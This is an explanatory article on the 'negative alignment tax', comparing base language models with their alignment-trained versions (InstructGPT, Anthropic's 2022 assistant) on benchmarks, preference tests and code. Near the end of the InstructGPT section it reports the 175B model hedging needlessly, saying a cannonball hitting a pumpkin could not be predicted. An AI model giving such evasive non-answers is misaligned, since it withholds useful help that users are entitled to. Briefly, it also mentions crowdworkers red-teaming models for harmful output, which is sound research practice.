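# The negative alignment tax in language models

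## Base models, alignment training and the sign of the tax

The alignment tax is the ability that a language model loses when its developers train it to follow people's intentions, tell the truth and avoid harm. Researchers usually expect some loss. In a number of experiments, however, the aligned model scored higher than the model its developers started from, so the tax was negative. The sign matters because developers have a reason to skip alignment training if it makes their model less capable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave this reason for wanting a method that avoids the tax.

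### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Given some text, it produces a likely continuation. This training doesn't single out questions as things to answer. In ordinary documents an answer often follows a question, but in an exam paper the next line may well be another question. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives such lists of questions as the reason base models sometimes reply to a question with more questions.

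A base model may also answer correctly and then drift off topic. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, gives the name and the dates in office and stops. A grader that searches the output for the name would mark both correct, but a person choosing the better answer would readily choose Tülu's.

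Base models vary widely in how often they answer a question at all. Ouyang and colleagues showed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, a short program and asked what one of its variables was for. The output they print is four multiple-choice options with no answer, though they note that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and used another model to sort the responses into answers and continuations. When the prompt was only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered every time.

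Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models' pretraining data already included questions and answers joined together. In *Olmo 3*, which describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) state that they deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the later training of the base model, to prepare it for the training that followed. So some base models have already had part of the treatment whose effect a comparison with a base model is supposed to measure.

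### From base model to assistant

Post-training is all training after next-token pretraining. Some of it is alignment training, meant to make the model follow its users' and developers' intentions, tell the truth and avoid harm. Some is meant to teach skills such as mathematics or programming. The standard method has three steps, and the version that Ouyang and colleagues used to make InstructGPT is still the usual example.

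Alignment training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contract workers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of requests followed by good responses, so an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. SFT is usually called instruction tuning when the training set covers many tasks phrased as instructions.

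Next comes the reward model. Workers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate model to give every answer a single number, *r*, such that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer a worker would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If two answers have equal scores, the worker is equally likely to choose either one, and an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being chosen. This step gives the researchers an automatic substitute for the workers' judgement that they can use as often as they like, but it does not change the assistant itself.

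In the last step, the fine-tuned model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model scores text less reliably when it is unlike its training data. Reward modelling and this step together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF changes which of its possible answers the model tends to give. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a particular response token by token, whereas RLHF scores whole responses and also pushes the model away from bad ones.

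Newer recipes also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Some use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces human preferences with a program that confirms that the model's answer is right or that its code passes the tests. In Lambert's rough account, supervised fine-tuning teaches format, preference training mostly changes style and adds a smaller gain in ability, and verifiable rewards raise scores wherever a program can check the answer.

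### Zero-shot and few-shot testing

A base model may not answer a plain question, so its score depends heavily on how the tester asks. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question, all in the same format, and leaves the final answer blank. Even if the examples contain no useful knowledge, they make an answer the natural continuation and show the format the grader expects.

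Researchers still normally use few-shot prompts with base models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses three examples because base models do not reliably follow instructions without them, and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) does the same. The second paper also runs every test twice, once with the lists and emphasis left in the examples and once with them removed, because models pick up the formatting of the examples along with the task.

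The test is still not neutral. Lambert notes that a few-shot test counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong, and that changing the format can drop a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. With multiple-choice questions, the tester can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D and taking the highest as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This method is more common for base models, while post-trained models usually have to write out the answer. A base model's score from one table and an assistant's score from another may therefore come from quite different tests.

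Worked examples do not always give a base model its best score either. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, on the competition problems of the MATH-500 test, using four prompt formats and the same weights. It solved 69.0% of the problems when given only the question, 61.6% with four worked examples, 50.6% in Qwen's own chat format and none in a format borrowed from DeepSeek's R1 model.

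### The tax as a subtraction

In its widest sense the term covers any extra cost of building an aligned system. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum for discussion of AI safety, counts developers' time and additional computing as well as lost performance. From here on it means lost performance alone, which has a simple definition. In the form that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, give it, one chooses an evaluation, runs both models on it and subtracts:

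alignment tax = base model's score − aligned model's score

If a higher score means better performance, a positive result is a loss and a negative result is a gain. Sun and colleagues write the formula with a pretrained model as the starting point, but the models in their experiments had already been instruction-tuned before safety training began. A tax measured from an instruction-tuned model is a different quantity from one measured from the base model.

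In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report both a positive and a negative tax. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%, a tax of 3.9 points. On MATH-500, the much smaller Llama3-3B solved 29.0% before tuning and 67.2% after, a tax of −38.2 points.

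The base models generated their attempts with a method that forces a different first token each time, chosen because earlier work had found that it brings out reasoning in base models. The tuned models used ordinary sampling. This difference probably favours the base models, if it favours either, so the gain on MATH-500 is the more reliable of the two results.

### Three questions that can change the sign

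To interpret any such figure, readers need to know what the base model was given, what the researchers measured, and whether alignment training or some other part of post-training produced the gain.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) shows that a base model's score can depend heavily on how its response begins. The base version of Olmo 3 7B solved 42% of MATH-500 at the first attempt, while a version with additional reinforcement learning solved 75%, a difference of −33 points. When the researchers fixed the first two tokens of the base model's response, a full stop with two line breaks followed by the word "Okay", it solved 78%, and the difference became +3. The cue contains no example and no instruction to reason. The researchers chose it without using correct answers, by taking the opening, from those the model was already likely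 to produce, after which its repeated answers agreed with each other most. Results like this are why researchers distinguish elicitation, which makes a model reliably show an ability it already had, from capability creation, which gives it a new one.

A tuned model can score lower than its base model. With eight examples in the GSM8K prompt, the tuned Llama3-70B scored 3.9 points below its base model, and when Munjal and colleagues removed the examples, the gap grew to 32.7 points. They take this as a sign that tuned models rely on examples to bring out their reasoning. The tuned model solves nine in ten of these problems when given examples, so it has presumably not lost its ability to do arithmetic. Some of the gap may come from how it lays out its answers, but their data do not settle whether it does.

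The choice of grading software can change the size and even the sign of the measured difference between a base model and its tuned version. Answers to MATH-500 are written in mathematical notation, and graders differ in what they accept. For Kimi-K2, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the tuned version scored 0.4 points above the base model with one grader and 0.4 points below it with another. For Qwen3-14B, the base model led by 10.8 points with the first grader and 0.8 with the second. The sign of a half-point difference is also unreliable because scores vary even when the setup is held constant. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team, under those conditions, found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most evaluations of reasoning models.

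A larger question is which ability to test. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on how well their probabilities match people's choices in strategic games, and its title gives the conclusion. Training a model towards answers that people approve of could well make it a better adviser but worse at predicting what people do. The paper also collects earlier findings that tuning narrows the range of a model's outputs and makes its stated confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. A test of school mathematics would show none of these losses, and people disagree about which qualities should count as capability.

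Attribution is the hardest of the three to establish. The reinforcement learning in Wang and colleagues' comparison rewarded correct answers and did not train for honesty, avoiding harm or following anyone's intentions. The 33-point gain therefore came from practice at solving problems and is not a negative alignment tax. Most current assistants mix this kind of skill training with alignment training. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Mathematics and coding supply about half of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. Even the preference stage is largely skill training, because Ettinger and colleagues paired answers from a strong reasoning model with answers from a much weaker one so that the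 two would differ in the quality of their reasoning.

Munjal and colleagues say they cannot tell which component of tuning caused the differences they found. Crediting alignment training with a gain requires comparing two models that share a base and all their skill training, and differ only in whether they were trained on the alignment data. For most models, outsiders can only compare a released assistant with its own base model, which does not meet that condition.

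## InstructGPT: a small model preferred to one a hundred times larger

InstructGPT comes closer to that condition than most assistants do. Ouyang and colleagues made it by training GPT-3 on human demonstrations and rankings, without a separate stage of training in mathematics or programming. The two models have the same architecture, so they differ only in that added training. In the paper's main result, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

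### Training data and test prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best. The contractors supplied the training data and made the main comparisons at the end.

Each of the three training steps had its own prompts. The contractors wrote nearly 90% of the roughly 13,000 prompts used for supervised fine-tuning. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this step produced many more comparisons than prompts. Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels.

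The customers had typed these prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, while using an earlier version of InstructGPT. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. Over 96% of the data was in English. For the final test, the researchers used only prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data.

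They trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (1.3B, 6B and 175B). All three learned from the same 6B reward model, so the smallest InstructGPT had a judge more than four times its own size. During reinforcement learning, each model was adjusted to increase the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + γ log π(z)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer, and *r* is the reward model's score for that answer. π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π_SFT is the probability that its fine-tuned starting point gives it. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from that starting point. In the third term, *z* is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and the term rewards the model for still assigning such text high probability. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. They also trained versions without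 the third term, but InstructGPT refers to the models trained with it.

The contractors compared every model's outputs with those of a 175B model that had only supervised fine-tuning. They judged GPT-3 both with plain prompts and with a few-shot prefix added to each prompt to get it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, a reasonable but far from exhaustive search, and kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

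### What the contractors preferred

Among the 175B models, plain GPT-3 did worst, followed by few-shot GPT-3, then the supervised model, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best. The 1.3B InstructGPT beat the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given the few-shot prompt. In direct comparisons at equal size, the contractors chose the 175B InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and over few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time (±4 points).

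The contractors also recorded what was wrong with each answer. InstructGPT more often attempted the task it was given and kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. On closed-domain tasks such as summarising an article, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made something up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT also beat two versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had tuned on existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. One was trained on about a million examples from the FLAN collection, and the other on about a million from T0. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, both with a margin of error of 4 points. The two models did better than plain GPT-3 but only about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot text. Ouyang and colleagues note that such collections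 favor tasks that are easy to grade, like classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Much of InstructGPT's advantage over these models therefore probably comes from training on the sort of request that appeared in the test.

### How much of the gap a few-shot prompt closes

The drop from 85% to 71% suggests that part of GPT-3's disadvantage was only a matter of prompting. Percentages are an awkward measure of how large a part, because moving from 50% to 60% takes a smaller improvement than moving from 85% to 95%. A Bradley–Terry model deals with this by applying the reward model's formula to whole competitors: each has a single strength, and the gap between two strengths gives the chance of a win. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, do the same in different units:

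P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A wins a share *p* of the comparisons, the gap between the two ratings is therefore

R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

For plain GPT-3, *p* is 0.85, so the odds are 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.67, and the gap is about 301 points. For few-shot GPT-3, the odds are 0.71 / 0.29, or about 2.45, and the gap is about 156 points. The few-shot text therefore narrowed the gap by about 145 points, or roughly half. If the two win rates are moved to opposite ends of their margins of error, that share ranges from about a quarter to nearly two thirds.

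The calculation puts all three models on a single scale, which assumes that InstructGPT is equally strong against every opponent. That may not be true of people's preferences, since a model could be good at exactly what one opponent does badly. The comparisons with FLAN and T0 test this assumption. Against the common opponent, InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. On a single scale, InstructGPT should then beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time and the T0 model about 88%. The measured figures were 78% and 79%, so the assumption overestimates InstructGPT's win rate by about nine points in both cases.

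Noise in the judgements may explain some of this. Two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, and when choices depend partly on taste or carelessness, win rates stay well below 100%. This noise shrinks large gaps more than small ones. If it also affected the comparisons with GPT-3, the original gap was really more than 301 points, and the few-shot text closed somewhat more than half of it.

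### Other judges and other prompts

The contractors who made the final comparisons had also produced the training data, so InstructGPT might simply have learned their tastes. To check this, the researchers hired a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test or contributed any training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. Both checks used people from the same labour market, though, and Ouyang and colleagues say that broader groups of users need more study.

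The prompts were another possible source of bias, because people who write for a model that follows instructions tend to write instructions, which a base model handles badly. So the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these are the beginning of a document, such as a numbered list of baby names that stops at the third number or an essay outline with only its first lines filled in. The results changed little, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. This is the more important of the two checks because it gave the base model the kind of text it was trained to continue.

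### The small model's truthfulness

The size comparison looks weaker for truthfulness. The researchers measured this with *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Some people would get each one wrong because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the 175B GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

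An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always said "I have no comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also rate whether each answer is informative, and report how often answers are both. A person with internet access answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and 87% both truthfully and informatively. GPT-3 did best with a prompt that told it to avoid common myths, when 58% of its answers were truthful and 21% were both.

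Larger models generally did worse on this test. With the standard prompt, GPT-3 answered 37% of questions truthfully at its smallest size and 20% at 175B. Lin and colleagues favour the explanation that larger models are better at reproducing what people write, including their mistakes. Beating a much larger base model on truthfulness is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and a base model of the same size is a better comparison.

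In that comparison, human judges rated the 1.3B InstructGPT slightly less truthful than the 1.3B GPT-3, while the other models trained with reinforcement learning made small but significant gains. The 1.3B InstructGPT is the same model that people preferred to a base model over a hundred times its size.

An automatic judge gave more favorable results. It rated 28.5% of the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers as both truthful and informative, compared with 19.3% for GPT-3 of the same size. At 175B, the figures were 68.9% for InstructGPT and 25.1% for GPT-3. Lin and colleagues had warned that this kind of judge has trouble with answers of several sentences and tends to mark long ones as informative. The first version of the InstructGPT paper said the model was truthful and informative "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only "more often" and thanked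 Lin and Evans for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

### Preferred, but not more able

Standard tests show the difference between preference and ability most clearly. The scores below come from Ouyang and colleagues, who gave the models worked examples in the prompt. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about a passage, and DROP's often require counting or arithmetic. Both are scored by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with the reference answer. BLEU is a similar measure for translations.

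| Test | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

The 1.3B InstructGPT scores at least 11 points below the 175B GPT-3 on every test here, and 23 points below on HellaSwag. Its scores are close to those of the small base model it was trained from. Alignment training made it more useful to the people judging it, but did not bring its ability close to the larger model's.

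At 175B, the tax was −2.9 points on HellaSwag but positive on DROP and translation. It was much larger without the continued training on pretraining text. Reinforcement learning alone lowered scores from 69.8 to 52.0 on SQuADv2, from 35.3 to 27.8 on DROP and from 39.9 to 26.6 on translation. Even with the continued training, InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on all three when the prompt had no worked examples.

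People can prefer a less able model because a model can lose a preference test by writing the wrong kind of text, just as it can by lacking the knowledge to answer. When the researchers asked the 175B GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments, which even a modest story would easily beat. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the problem, but note that GPT-3 can do such tasks with more careful prompting.

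The test also included few prompts where the larger model's knowledge could help. Most prompts asked for writing or ideas, and the contractors generally skipped prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. They also had to guess what the customer wanted, because they had not written the prompts. Their choices are good evidence about which model is the better assistant for everyday requests, but they don't reliably show which could solve harder problems.

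Format alone doesn't explain the preference, though. Even when few-shot text showed GPT-3 what kind of response to give, the 175B InstructGPT won 71% of the time. InstructGPT also made up facts half as often, which is an improvement for anyone who needs a reliable summary. But it had faults that the contractors' judgements may have encouraged. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

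### The cost compared with pretraining

Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day at a million billion operations per second. Pretraining the 175B GPT-3 took 3,640 of these. Supervised fine-tuning at that size took 4.9, about 0.13% as much, and training the 175B InstructGPT took 60, about 1.6%. Because this training improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did, they conclude that aligning existing models was a better investment at the time than training larger ones, at least for their customers' requests. As *Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the figures leave out the cost of collecting human labels.

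OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, describes the training as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. It argues that the training could teach the model only a limited amount because it used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining. This makes elicitation the more likely explanation for the gains but does not prove it. A small amount of training can still have a large effect, since the same procedure took 18 points off a SQuADv2 score.

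*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a method as the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. For InstructGPT it gives a factor of about 3,900 on preference ratings and 130 on some language benchmarks, but warns that there are reasons to doubt both. One problem is that the factor becomes huge wherever extra pretraining barely helps. If larger base models are hardly any better at responding to instructions, almost any method that teaches them to respond will look equivalent to an enormous increase in size.

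### Small tuned models in other studies

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI forerunner of InstructGPT, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with summaries by the posts' own authors. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3B model trained on human feedback 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, 43% of the time.

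This comparison doesn't measure the alignment tax, because the larger model was not a base model. But InstructGPT leaves open whether learning from preferences improves the work itself or only helps a model understand the task, and this result helps answer that. Both models had been trained to write summaries, so neither was likely to mistake the task, yet readers preferred the smaller model's summaries. Learning from preferences therefore improved the summaries themselves, at least in readers' judgment. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues calculate that length explains about a third of the difference between feedback and imitation at 6.7B. After they corrected for length, people still preferred the 6.7B feedback model's summaries to those written by the posts' own authors about 65% of the time.

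InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 in a separate evaluation of summaries. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), human evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones 35% of the time and GPT-3's 19% of the time, give or take 4 to 5 points.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a study by an outside group, ran many companies' models through the same tests and compared their accuracy instead of human preference. An instruction-tuned Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters ranked among the three most accurate, just behind TNLG v2, which has 530 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The two models came from different developers, so some of the smaller model's strength may come from its pretraining rather than its tuning.

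## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: higher benchmark scores for large models only

Comparing a model with its own base version avoids this problem, and doing so at several sizes shows whether the tax depends on scale. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for seven Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Alignment training lowered the smaller models' scores on standard tests but raised those of the two largest, the 13B and 52B models. The paper calls these gains "alignment bonuses". Much the same group had used the word "bonuses" a few months earlier in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), where a passage about prompting is headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

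### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness

Crowdworkers held written conversations with Anthropic's models and saw two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. Most of the paper's results are based on about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and the researchers' own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time.

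Bai and colleagues then trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning, as with InstructGPT. But they did not mix pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to protect test scores, and they used no demonstrations written by contractors. They set the penalty for moving away from the starting model at 0.001, compared with 0.02 for InstructGPT.

In place of demonstrations they used a prompt. Askell and colleagues had written fourteen imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They then trained a model to behave without this prompt as it would have behaved with it, a technique they call context distillation. If *C* is the prompt and *X* is the text that follows, training minimises

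L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here p₀ is the probability the original model assigns to the text with the prompt, and p_θ is the probability the new model assigns without it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Bai and colleagues used the 52B model's probabilities as the target for models of every size, so the smaller models learned to imitate a much larger one.

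No part of this recipe is designed to teach mathematics, science or general knowledge, so the comparison comes closer than most comparisons to isolating the effect of alignment training. However, it does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the distilled prompt.

### Gains on six of seven tests

The researchers tested the models on seven language benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as abstract algebra. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA have multiple-choice science questions, for instance about photosynthesis or deep-sea fish. HellaSwag is the sentence-continuation test that OpenAI also used. In Lambada, the model must supply a passage's missing last word. TriviaQA has general knowledge questions without answer options.

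RLHF lowered the small models' average zero-shot score and raised that of the 13B and 52B models. The two large models' few-shot scores stayed about the same. Bai and colleagues plot these results as curves without printing the values, and describe the improvements as modest. Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports gains on nearly all zero-shot and few-shot tests, whereas Bai and colleagues' own summary says few-shot performance stayed the same.

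TriviaQA was the only zero-shot test on which the large models did not improve. It depends more than the others on recalling a particular fact, and alignment training adds few facts. The wording of answers may also matter, because the grader checks them against a list of accepted answers, and a model trained to reply conversationally may phrase a correct answer differently. Bai and colleagues warn more generally that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs, so every answer that a rigid test accepts may have become unlikely.

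### Why the few-shot result points to elicitation

Worked examples teach a model hardly any algebra or biology. If RLHF had given the 52B model new knowledge or better reasoning, the RLHF version should have kept its lead when both versions received the same examples. It did not, so RLHF probably helped in much the same way as the examples, by giving the model a better grasp of what the question called for. The averages don't rule out that RLHF added some ability and made the model worse at using examples by a similar amount, but that would be a coincidence.

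RLHF also supplied much less than the examples did. A simple way to express this is the share of the base model's zero-shot disadvantage that alignment training removes:

share = (aligned zero-shot − base zero-shot) / (base few-shot − base zero-shot)

Bai and colleagues argue that a truly helpful model would reach 1, because it should need only an instruction to do what the base model does after seeing examples. They write that their models are "very far" from this. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the share was slightly under half. Askell and colleagues had already noticed that putting other TruthfulQA questions and answers in the prompt raised scores much more than their fourteen conversations did. They took this as a sign that the test is not in itself a hard alignment problem.

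Bai and colleagues ask whether RLHF teaches new skills or concentrates the model on some of its existing behaviours. They tracked the KL divergence between the model in training and its starting point, and found that for much of training the reward rose in proportion to the square root of that divergence, as one would expect while the model is still close to its starting point. They suggest treating whatever the model learns in this phase as existing behaviour, though they call the question subtle and "perhaps ill-defined".

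In a separate experiment, the distilled 52B model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that the reward model scored highest. In a very rough comparison, crowdworkers liked these answers about as much as those of the final RLHF assistants, or somewhat less. The earlier model could therefore already produce much of what people preferred in the assistants.

### Better code without coding lessons

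The coding test is the most striking case because the alignment data had so little to do with programming. Bai and colleagues took models that had received extra training on Python code from GitHub and gave them the usual RLHF on conversations. The feedback contained hardly any code, because nobody had asked the crowdworkers to test the models' programming and most of them probably could not have judged it.

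HumanEval gives a model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result to see whether it works. RLHF again lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. The 3B model has no result because its training was too unstable.

Bai and colleagues worried that the gain might depend on how they sampled the answers. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours the most likely next token, and top-p cuts off the unlikely ones. RLHF already makes a model's output less varied, so settings that suit the base model may not suit the trained one. For the 52B models, they therefore tried five temperatures with two top-p values and gave each model the best of the ten combinations. They repeated this for pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, at seven values of *k*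 from 1 to 100, and the RLHF model did better at every value.

That rules out poor sampling settings as the cause. It also makes it less likely that RLHF only made the model give its most likely answer more often, since the base model still scored lower at 100 attempts.

In a further control, the researchers gave the base code model a prompt describing a helpful, honest assistant and including several short conversations, a couple of them about code. The prompt then has a user ask for the function, and the assistant begins its reply by saying that it has tested the code and knows it is correct. With this prompt, the base model did slightly better than the RLHF model across many values of *k*.

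The prompt does not change the weights, so the base model must already have been able to write code at the level that RLHF reached. The pass@k curves alone would have suggested that RLHF had added a new ability, because even 100 attempts with a plain prompt did not bring out what a different prompt did. The published comparison adds only the prompted base model, so it does not show whether the same prompt would have improved the RLHF model further.

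Askell and colleagues had seen the same dependence on size without reinforcement learning. They gave their code models the prompt of conversations and tested them on HumanEval and on QuixBugs, another set of short Python problems. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, and the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better. On Lambada, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but changing the test's format affected them far more. So at least for code, the reversal between small and large models can occur without changing the models' weights. Askell and colleagues suppose that the prompt confuses small models but that larger ones can use it.

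### The same test with buggy code in the prompt

Bai and colleagues also put faulty code in the prompt before asking for the function. This usually makes a code model do worse, which makes sense for a system that predicts text, since a file with bugs is likely to contain more of them. A programmer's assistant should still write correct code, but the RLHF models did no better than the base code models on this test, even after another search over sampling settings.

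Other studies have measured how strongly faulty context affects code models. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, altered single operators in the unfinished programs that models had to complete. One such change cut the pass rate of CodeGen-2B-mono, a 2-billion-parameter Python model, by more than half. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on places in real Java projects where programmers had once made mistakes. The models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the original ones. In both studies the models had to continue the suspect code itself, which differs somewhat from ignoring bad code earlier in the prompt.

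The buggy prompts matter for the alignment bonus because they test whether the model writes working code or imitates the code in the prompt. Both lead to the same answer when the prompt is clean but to different answers when it is buggy, and RLHF gave no advantage on the buggy prompts. One possible explanation is that the buggy code suggests a careless author, whom the model continues to imitate.

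### Is there a reason to deploy the base model?

Bai and colleagues ask whether alignment training compromises a model's abilities, and for large models their answer is "an almost-categorical no". They add that aligned models are likely to be easier to use and deploy, so they see little reason to deploy models without alignment training.

Their benchmark results support the first claim for the 13B and 52B models, but one measurement showed the opposite. The researchers had code models assign probabilities to answers from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other questions. The RLHF models were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones but worse at predicting the text of either. Someone who wants a model of what people write rather than an assistant would therefore have a reason to keep the base version.

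The test scores give less support to the advice about deployment. Someone who wanted only the best HumanEval score could have used the base code model with a good prompt, and someone who had worked examples would have lost nothing on the language tests by using the base model. The better argument for the advice is that crowdworkers preferred the RLHF assistants by a wide margin to the distilled models they started from. Training also saves space, since Askell and colleagues' full prompt would take up more than half of their models' 8,192-token context window.

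The case for RLHF is also stronger for an assistant that strangers will use than for a tool used by experts. The paper reports that training only for helpfulness made models easier to misuse, so harmlessness had to be part of the training even though it conflicts with helpfulness.

### How much of the pattern comes from size

Bai and colleagues explain why only large models scored higher by pointing to earlier findings that larger models learn from fewer examples and forget less of what they knew. They see aligned behavior as one more skill, which a large model can acquire without losing others. However, their experiment does not isolate the effect of size.

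Nearly all the feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so the small models' text differed more from the reward model's training data than the largest assistant's did. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be why the small models scored lower on benchmarks after training. They also trained the larger models for longer, because the larger models' training was more stable. The small models did learn something from the feedback, since crowdworkers preferred them to the models they started from. As with the smallest InstructGPT, people preferred the trained model even though its test scores had not improved.

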